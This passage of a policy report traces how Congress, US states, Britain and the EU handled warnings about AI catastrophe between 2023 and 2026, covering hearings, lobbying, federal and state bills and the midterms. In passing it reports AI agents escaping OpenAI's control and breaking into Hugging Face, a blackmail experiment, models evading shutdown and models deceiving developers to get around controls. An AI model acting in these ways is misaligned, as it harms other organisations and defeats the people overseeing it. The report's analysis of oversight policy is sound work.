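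National security is also an argument against slowing down. Trump said he postponed the May order because it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), an opinion article, points out that once officials treat leading in technology as a security need, they can call any slowdown dangerous. Someone who persuades the White House that AI is as powerful as a weapon may therefore get secret tests and export controls but lose any chance of a pause.

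OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was the best opportunity so far to present loss of control as a security problem, because an AI system had broken into another company. It helped produce a task force under an intelligence chief but did not lead to compulsory tests. The June order's tests could still find something similar. A president who ignores Bengio might believe the NSA if it reported that a model had resisted its operators. But the tests are secret, so Congress and the public might not learn of such a finding unless the president chose to tell them.

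## How Congress has received the warnings, and what elections changed

Before a warning about AI can lead to a law, members of Congress have to hear it, believe at least some of it, put it ahead of other business, agree on a bill, and find the votes to pass it. Between 2023 and 2026, members of both parties heard the warnings and believed at least part of them, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to guard against a catastrophe.

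### Hearings, forums and a road map

The warnings easily got Congress's attention in 2023. In March, the month of the pause letter, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told the House Oversight Committee that the country lacked the laws, public education and government expertise to manage AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that heard Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Russell, proposed a licensing system that year. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, developers of advanced models would have had to register with a federal agency, which could audit the models and issue or refuse licenses.

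Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, preferred to build agreement first, through nine closed-door forums. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall writing to him in June 2023 to object to off-the-record meetings, and they still call his decision a "consequential mistake". A senator can ask a basic question in private without looking foolish. But nothing said in private is a commitment, and voters can't tell who was persuaded or by whom.

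Schumer's group published its road map for AI legislation in May 2024. The road map and the material released with it mentioned existential risk once, noting that some participants in one forum were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic. It left the legislation to the usual committees. The senators may not have dismissed the danger, since a bipartisan document tends to contain only what all its authors can accept, but months of meetings had not produced anything they were willing to propose together.

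In April 2024 the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King proposed federal safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats from AI. The safeguards would apply only to the largest models. Romney doubted the plan would pass that year, "because we move as slow as molasses", and he left the Senate in January 2025.

### What the lobbyists changed

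In the same months, IBM and Meta, which opposed licensing, led a loosely coordinated campaign joined by Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China.

Roll Call reports that IBM and its subsidiaries spent $5.6 million lobbying Congress in 2023, on AI and other subjects, and sent as many as 100 executives to Washington in June 2024. An IBM officer had told a Schumer forum that AI was not an existential risk and needed no licensing. IBM wanted courts to make developers and users pay for any harm they caused. It also favored open-source AI, which anyone can inspect and modify, while OpenAI and Microsoft kept their models closed. Companies with closed models could probably have complied with a licensing system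 more easily, so companies on both sides of the argument had money at stake.

Two of the House's leading members on AI became more demanding during this period. Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, had once said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems. By spring 2024 he was saying that fear alone was not enough to justify a law and that he needed to know what harm it was meant to prevent. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the House AI task force with him, called licensing "the wrong path". He said the dangers of AI did not include "an army of evil robots", and he thought his colleagues had become more realistic about the risks.

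Obernolte had spoken with IBM and its allies for months, so the lobbying may well have influenced him. But Lieu's question was fair whoever prompted it, because a law has to say what it forbids. Lieu told Roll Call that June that he was still concerned about existential risk. He and a colleague had just added a provision to the House's draft defense bill that would require a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The danger of losing control of a superintelligence was not specific enough to address in a similar provision.

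### Members raise superintelligence themselves

A year later, members brought up loss of control without much prompting. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Jill Tokuda (D-Hawaii) asked whether a loss of control in any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson (R-South Dakota) suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Neal Dunn (R-Florida) mentioned Anthropic's blackmail experiment, and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) asked about AI that does AI research. Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-Illinois) said he was working on a bill that would require AGI to share human values and obey human laws.

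The committee's work concerns foreign threats, and it had invited a witness who took superintelligence seriously. Views in Congress as a whole had shifted less. The scoring of members' public statements in January 2026 found only about 20 who seemed to take AGI seriously.

House Republican leaders also made it harder for interested members to work together by declining to renew the bipartisan task force in 2025. In POLITICO's *Trump’s partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill* (2026), Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained that they had "turned over the keys largely to the White House". Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, said the debate had "become rapidly partisan" and was thinking of giving up on the issue.

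On 16 April 2026, days after Anthropic announced Mythos, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. According to an account reproduced by Representative Min's office (*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026), Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to fund safety research because people needed to know more about how the models work.

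Others at the roundtable wanted to talk about pornographic deepfakes, federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, the war with Iran, and energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how a district could attract AI firms. The discussion suggests why lawmakers who believe the warnings often don't prioritize them. Crane's question was one of at least half a dozen, and none of the others depended on its answer. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place.

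### The vote of 99 to 1

The most lopsided vote on AI so far was about state laws. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill, which passed the House by one vote. By late June, according to Transformer, under the Senate's version states that regulated AI would lose their share of $500 million in new broadband funding. Industry groups lobbied hard for the moratorium, and a group funded by Meta announced that it was spending at least a million dollars on advertising.

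On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote showed that the industry could lose badly in a Republican Senate even with party leaders on its side, but it was a poor measure of how many senators feared AI. Six Republicans, including Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Rick Scott, had objected or expressed dissatisfaction before the vote. Together with the 47 members of the Democratic caucus, they made up 53 senators, enough to remove the provision from a bill that needed only a simple majority. The other 46 Republicans who voted to remove it, including Ted Cruz, who had championed it, had little to gain by voting to keep a provision that was already losing.

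The objectors had different reasons, including states' rights, children's safety and the protection of musicians from imitation. One of them, Scott, later made light of the extinction warnings. It is also easier to agree on removing a ban than on writing a rule, and senators who wanted different policies could all vote to let the states decide.

### Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the company's control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Hawley wrote to Altman that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate, and he called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". In the letter, he asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

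Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat running for reelection, introduced a bill that month to test the most advanced models before release. In a draft speech quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he shared the fear that AI's effects "could be catastrophic" but added that nobody was going to put the genie back in the bottle. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, by contrast, announced on 3 September that they would introduce legislation to ban superintelligence. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies.

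Five days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, giving up his equity. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes his post on X, where he warned that AI's developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science and was staying there, replied that this was true. He put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another current employee, wrote that extinction could happen "in the next few years".

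Axios' *The AI twilight zone* points out that Amodei and others had said similar things for years without causing panic in Congress. Coxon gave up his job, which was evidence that he meant what he said, and colleagues with no obvious reason to embarrass their employer confirmed his account. He also spoke less than two months after many members had learned about Hugging Face, and eight weeks before an election. Nobody knows how widely the same post would have spread a year earlier.

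### How the parties responded

Within three days dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, wanted Congress to "act with urgency", and Don Beyer of Virginia hoped the warnings would help his colleagues understand the need for broad regulation.

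A few Republicans reacted similarly. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, better known for her loyalty to Trump than for interest in technology policy, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Moran, who had asked about AI research at the 2025 hearing, was more cautious. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking, but he also sponsored the bill to require a kill switch.

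Other Republicans suspected a commercial motive. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, sees "rent-seeking by giant companies", an attempt to profit from rules instead of better products. Scott recalled from his time as governor of Florida that companies asking for regulation usually wanted less competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own security products.

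These objections hardly answered Coxon, who had left the industry and had nothing to sell, though they applied better to the chief executives. The senators still wanted something done. Budd thought engineers should concentrate on safety, but without slowing down while China raced ahead. Two weeks earlier, Cruz had called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. That was a considerable change from an earlier hearing where, IAPP reported, he had called government guidance on AI "something out of Orwell". Cruz seems to have believed both that the danger was real and that the companies describing it hoped to profit from the response.

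Republican leaders were less interested. House Speaker Mike Johnson called fears for humanity overstated and said companies could "self-police". He worried that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump called the danger a hoax. Retiring Senator Thom Tillis, who had cast the lone vote for the moratorium on state laws in 2025, disagreed with Trump's claim but still wanted industry to write the first rules.

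One Democrat, the most senior in the party on a committee, disagreed with the rest of the party. Speaking anonymously, the member told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such "extreme predictions" usually undermined their own credibility. People who think Yudkowsky's near-certainty puts officials off worry about this reaction. Even so, the member agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a special committee on it, partly to save staff the trouble of learning the subject.

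People may be more candid when they comment anonymously, so some of the Democrats who called for action may have had similar doubts but little reason to express them. Their party controlled neither chamber, so they could easily demand laws that Republican leaders would have to pass. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. The party difference in September therefore reflects which party controlled Congress as well as how worried members of each party were.

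### What became of the bills

There were plenty of proposals to choose from.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety plans; stop states from regulating AI development for three years |
| Federal testing program | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
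| Kill switch | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require an off switch that people control; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Secure AI Development Act | Warner (D) | Test the most advanced models before release; set up voluntary incident reports |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence for good; pause advanced AI until a new agency has rules in place |
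| Senate draft | Cruz (R), Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Make companies take reasonable steps against major harm; override state AI laws |

None of the measures came to a vote in either chamber before the election. The House had four working days left when Solender's article appeared on 11 September, and Johnson used some of that time for a narrow bill on data centers. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's post.

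The Senate draft had the best chance, because John Thune was the majority leader and Cruz chaired the committee that would handle it. LaCasse, citing Semafor's sources, reports that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason for the draft. Negotiators considered putting companies under a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could have asked a developer to prove it was meeting that duty. Federal courts would also have had a role, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that the government might also have been able to block unsafe models.

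Cruz's willingness to consider such a law suggests that the warnings had some effect. But *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) already described arguments over how far the bill should go. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that his committee could take up the bill only after the election.

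Preemption of state laws was one of the main obstacles. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding them with a weak federal standard. On 16 September, organizations including the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they described the most advanced AI as posing "plausibly existential risks". They asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

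As a result, some of the people who most wanted a federal law opposed the kind that Republicans were most likely to accept. They may have had good reason, since a weak federal law that cancels stronger state laws could leave people less safe than no federal law. The Obernolte and Trahan bill had drawn the same objection in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Trahan later said that her bill should "just be the start".

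OpenAI took the other side of that argument about speed. On 9 September it emailed congressional offices asking them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that meaningful action mattered more than perfect policy. Members who suspected the company of wanting lenient rules passed before anyone wrote strict ones could take this as confirmation.

The kill switch is probably the easiest of the proposals to explain to voters, and a legislator can vote for it without believing that AI could cause human extinction. But somebody has to know when to use it, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breach, according to Sanders's office. A switch would also do little about copies of a model running on computers that the company doesn't control.

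The Sanders and Casar bill is much more drastic. It would ban systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow governments, as well as those with dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown. There is no agreed test for the first two. Evaluators can test whether a system evades shutdown, but some existing models have shown signs of doing so in experiments, so the bill's wording would determine whether it banned a future technology or products already on sale. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty".

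Sanders also arranged for colleagues to get a closed briefing from Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. His bill still had little chance in a Congress whose leaders wouldn't schedule a vote on a much milder one. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

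### A committee of its own

Several Democrats want a select committee to bring together AI work now spread over many committees. Lieu and Bill Foster of Illinois led the effort in the House, where the panel would be able to issue subpoenas. Ruben Gallego of Arizona called for a bipartisan committee after Coxon's resignation. In the Senate, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed one on 29 September, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

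The idea has wide support among House Democrats, Solender reports, but it threatens members who already have a say over AI. If the new panel took over hearings with famous executives, for example, the existing committees would lose publicity as well as power. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was reportedly open to it in September but had not decided.

A select committee could help warnings about AI get past the stages where they most often stall. It would give some members and staff a reason to work mainly on AI, and they could subpoena test results that companies would prefer to keep private. But Congress might treat creating the committee as a sufficient response. Schumer's forums also gave senators a place to refer the subject, and a year of meetings ended in instructions to other committees.

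Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes Senate Democrats still debating the proposal for a select committee in late November, after the election, as they looked for the fastest way to set up guardrails. Neither chamber had created one by then.

### Money on both sides

AI companies and their critics both spent heavily on the 2026 elections. The main industry group, a super PAC called Leading the Future, wants rapid development, lighter regulation, and a single federal law in place of state ones. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife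 gave another $25 million. Brockman was one of the group's largest donors while OpenAI was asking Congress for a safety law.

Meta had its own committees, which were ready to spend $65 million on state races (Arizona Capitol Times (2026)).

An opposing network, Public First, supported candidates who favored regulation, and its affiliates had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the researcher Molly White, who thought the contest between the two networks mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who founded Public First, expected to have half as much money as his opponents. He told NOTUS, "We have $50 million and 85% of the public sentiment."

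The industry's advantage in money didn't last. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that favored safety rules or opposed the power of AI companies. The industry's figure is surprisingly low for a network that had raised over $140 million. Either the count omits some of the network's spending, or the network kept a good deal in reserve. Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that the industry's committees also changed tactics before the election because of hostility from voters in both parties.

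### What the midterms showed

On 3 November, the industry's groups lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they supported lost too, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Two groups that Gage classes as populist opposed 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost. Of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, 40 went against the industry.

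These results don't prove that opposing AI wins elections, because Democrats were winning almost everywhere. They took both chambers, and *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats changed hands, along with more than two dozen House districts. Democrats even won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. A group that backs Republicans in such a year will see most of its candidates lose, whatever its position on AI.

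The record of 11 out of 11 is also weaker evidence of the AI groups' influence than it seems. If each candidate had a 90 percent chance of losing without the groups' involvement, all 11 would lose about 31 percent of the time, and more often in a wave election, when races tend to go the same way. Such high chances are plausible because campaign groups prefer to attack candidates who might lose. Nobody has compared the 11 with similar candidates whom the groups left alone.

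In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This suggests the issue had become more salient, but the question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity bills and one who feared extinction would have given the same answer. Voters can also call something a major factor when they would have voted the same way without it. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

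The election removed the leaders who had kept the bills off the floor, so its effect on AI policy doesn't depend much on whether AI affected the election. Hashim thinks their removal has made strong AI legislation much more likely.

### The Congress that meets in January

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer for the post of majority leader, has made AI a central part of his campaign. On 19 November he said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the speed at which the risks were arriving. He also wants to change Senate procedures that let bills opposed by powerful companies languish, according to *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026).

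The same day, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a senator of the majority party, wrote to both candidates, who were in line to decide what the Senate votes on, asking for a plan they could start on their first day. His letter lists independent evaluation of models, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and rules to hold companies accountable (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). It also asks them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in charge. The idea of a ban comes directly from the warnings about loss of control.

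Van Hollen replied within days. His plan includes compulsory independent evaluations, liability for developers, and a joint committee of both chambers, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. It also covers energy costs, export controls and the industry's finances. The leadership contest was still undecided at the end of November. Such contests are rarely about technology policy, so this one is some evidence that AI had become a priority, at least among Democrats.

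The new majority can by itself hold hearings, demand documents and block Trump's nominees, but passing a law is harder. The table uses Hashim's highest estimate of how many seats Democrats might win.

| | Senate | House |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic seats, at most | 56 | 261 |
| Votes to pass most bills | 60 | 218 |
| Votes to override a veto | 67 | 290 |
| Republicans needed to pass a bill | 4 | 0 |
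| Republicans needed to override a veto | 11 | 29 |

It may not be hard to find four Republican senators to support something like Hawley's testing program. Finding eleven would be difficult if Trump still called the danger a hoax, because they would have to defy him on the record. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto should push Congress toward lighter regulation. Londono works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would favor lighter regulation anyway, but the vote count supports the prediction. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a spending or defense bill that Trump needs and see whether he would reject the whole bill.

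Trump opposed the last attempt at federal rules mostly on grounds of deregulation and competition with China. In the next Congress he may oppose them as a Democratic program. In his letter, Hickenlooper calls the coming two years an "audition" before the presidential election and hopes that a select committee will help make Democrats the party Americans trust on AI. That goal gives Democrats a good reason to act quickly, but it also gives the Republicans whose support they need a reason to withhold it.

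## How US states, Britain, the EU and China have received the warnings

If party conflict is the main reason Washington has done so little about the warnings, governments with less party conflict should have done more. Some have, but the best-known defeat for AI safety legislation outside Washington came in California, where Democrats held the governorship and large majorities in both chambers.

### California's first bill

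State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the state attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

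Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, the actors' union and more than 120 Hollywood celebrities. OpenAI and the AI researcher Andrew Ng opposed it. Ng preferred laws against specific abuses such as deepfake pornography. Some critics said the bill would entrench the largest AI companies, a claim that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's opposition.

The dispute also divided Democrats. Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047, which most Democrats in the state legislature supported. Republicans were less involved at first. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that none of the three Republicans on one committee voted either way in June 2024. The bill passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

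Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

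Newsom's first two objections to SB 1047 can't have been decisive, because they apply equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and takes no more account of where people use a model. But it requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have.

### From safety duties to disclosure

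After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group co-led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener used some of its recommendations in SB 53. In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Large developers publish a summary of the risks |
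| Shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Oversight | A new state board | Incident reports to the emergency services office |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million |

For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fine for a first offense fell from $100 million to $1 million. Legislators also weakened SB 53 in the Assembly by dropping a plan for audits starting in 2030, raising the revenue threshold above $100 million and removing whistleblower protection for contractors. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology and business groups still opposed it or demanded changes.

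The votes suggest that the weaker duties mattered more to the governor than to the legislature. The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, with all ten Republican senators in favor (California Legislature, 2025). But at that point the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Once it included the duty to publish safety plans, the Senate approved it by only 29–8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), almost the same margin as for SB 1047. The Assembly passed it by 59–7, a wider margin than for SB 1047.

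Assembly member Macedo, a Republican, voted for SB 53 in committee on 1 July (Open States, *Vote on SB 53*, 2025) and against it on 11 September (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Assembly Committee Rollcalls*, 2025). Her Republican colleague Diane Dixon voted for it both times, so opposition was not a firm party position.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), describes "commonsense guardrails" that would let innovation continue.

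People who disagree about the danger can still agree on disclosure, because skeptics can expect the reports to reveal little cause for alarm, while those who are worried can expect them to supply the missing evidence. The working group compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking caused cancer. Disclosure also requires little extra work from the leading developers, which already publish documents describing their models, though the level of detail varies considerably.

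The warnings still influenced the law. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. The committee's analysis cites the 2023 extinction statement and Anthropic's blackmail experiment, but also notes that experts disagree about how serious the danger is.

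But a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate rule covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 injured nobody, so a similar incident might not be reportable unless the agents had also deceived their developer in this way.

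### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature was more willing than its governor to restrict companies. In June 2025 the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which, like SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* gives the votes as 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly. Democrats held 41 Senate seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republican senators must have voted for the bill.

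Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, then proposed replacing the whole text. According to City & State (2025), legislators could not accept so much weakening, and their leaders won back some of what Hochul had removed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces part of Hochul's memo setting out the agreement, which included a new state office to receive incident reports. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the result closely follows California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

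Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. Anthropic supported the bill, as did OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047. Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. All five senators who voted against it were Republicans, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), but at least 12 other Republican senators must have voted for it.

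| Bill | Lower house | Senate | What the governor did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | 48–16 | 30–9 | Vetoed it |
| California SB 53 | 59–7 | 29–8 | Signed it |
| New York RAISE Act | 119–22 | 58–1 | Signed it after agreeing on a rewrite |
| Illinois SB 315 | 110–0 | 52–5 | Signed it |

The sponsors in Illinois worked to win that support. Capitol News Illinois reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans and Anthropic by clarifying who could carry out an audit, what it should cover and how auditors would protect trade secrets. Another amendment made clear that private citizens couldn't sue under the act. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

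This law also addresses loss of control. IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* says it covers models that could cause more than $1 billion in damage through a "malfunction beyond human control". But the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, told Capitol News Illinois that a company could follow its plan exactly and still release something dangerous.

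OpenAI may have changed its position as much because of events in Washington as because of the bill's text. Attempts at federal preemption kept failing, and without a single national law, companies realistically faced 50 different state laws. An OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that similar laws in the three states could "create a de facto national direction of travel". According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), those laws already amount to a national framework. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so a company can hardly avoid them.

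All three states had Democratic governors and legislatures, and their Republicans could vote for a bill without having to defend it as their party's policy. In Republican-controlled Utah, a Republican legislator proposed a similar transparency bill in 2026, and it failed after the White House objected.

### Britain

Britain's Conservative government changed its tone within months. Its white paper on AI, published in March 2023, described existential risks as "high impact, low probability" and said little more about them. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI was an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

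Other people who took the danger seriously gained official roles. Sunak's government set up a task force on advanced AI under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay urging a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". The task force's advisers included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who later became head of AI safety at the American institute. Several of the people pressing for the new policy had links to effective altruism, as did many of the AI fellows in Washington.

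In October 2023, Sunak warned in a speech that humanity could completely lose control of a superintelligent AI. Heale (2023) thought the nickname "Dr Doom" suited him, in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*. Days later, Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Gill credits him with trying to lead but reports complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus", in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*. The summit produced a joint declaration, a deal to test companies' models before release, and an international panel of experts, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Sunak also created the AI Safety Institute to do the testing.

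None of this required a vote in Parliament or placed a legal duty on any company, which helps explain why the warnings entered British policy so quickly and why the industry had to do so little in response. Sunak said in the same October speech that Britain would not rush to regulate.

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. Hassabis addressed the new cabinet that November, and the New Statesman reports that ministers agreed at the meeting on the government's commitment to AI. By the end of 2025, the government had not published a bill on these models. More than a hundred parliamentarians have backed ControlAI's campaign for regulation, so a lack of interest in Parliament doesn't explain the delay.

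In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not on bias or free speech. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes British policy as having taken a "sharp turn".

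For people worried about extinction, the change was smaller than the new name suggests. The institute kept its research on loss of control, and the subjects Kyle removed were mostly those that concerned AI ethics critics. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for work on keeping AI systems acting as humans intend. Kyle supported the fund, arguing that AI already outperformed humans in some areas and had to act in people's interests.

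### The European Union

The European Union has gone furthest in turning worries about loss of control into legal duties, partly because it was already discussing a suitable law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product safety law, with nothing specific about models like the one behind ChatGPT. After ChatGPT came out, negotiators added rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk".

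The act presumes such a risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Its preamble mentions models that escape human intentions, copy themselves or train other models. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, which would be $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million.

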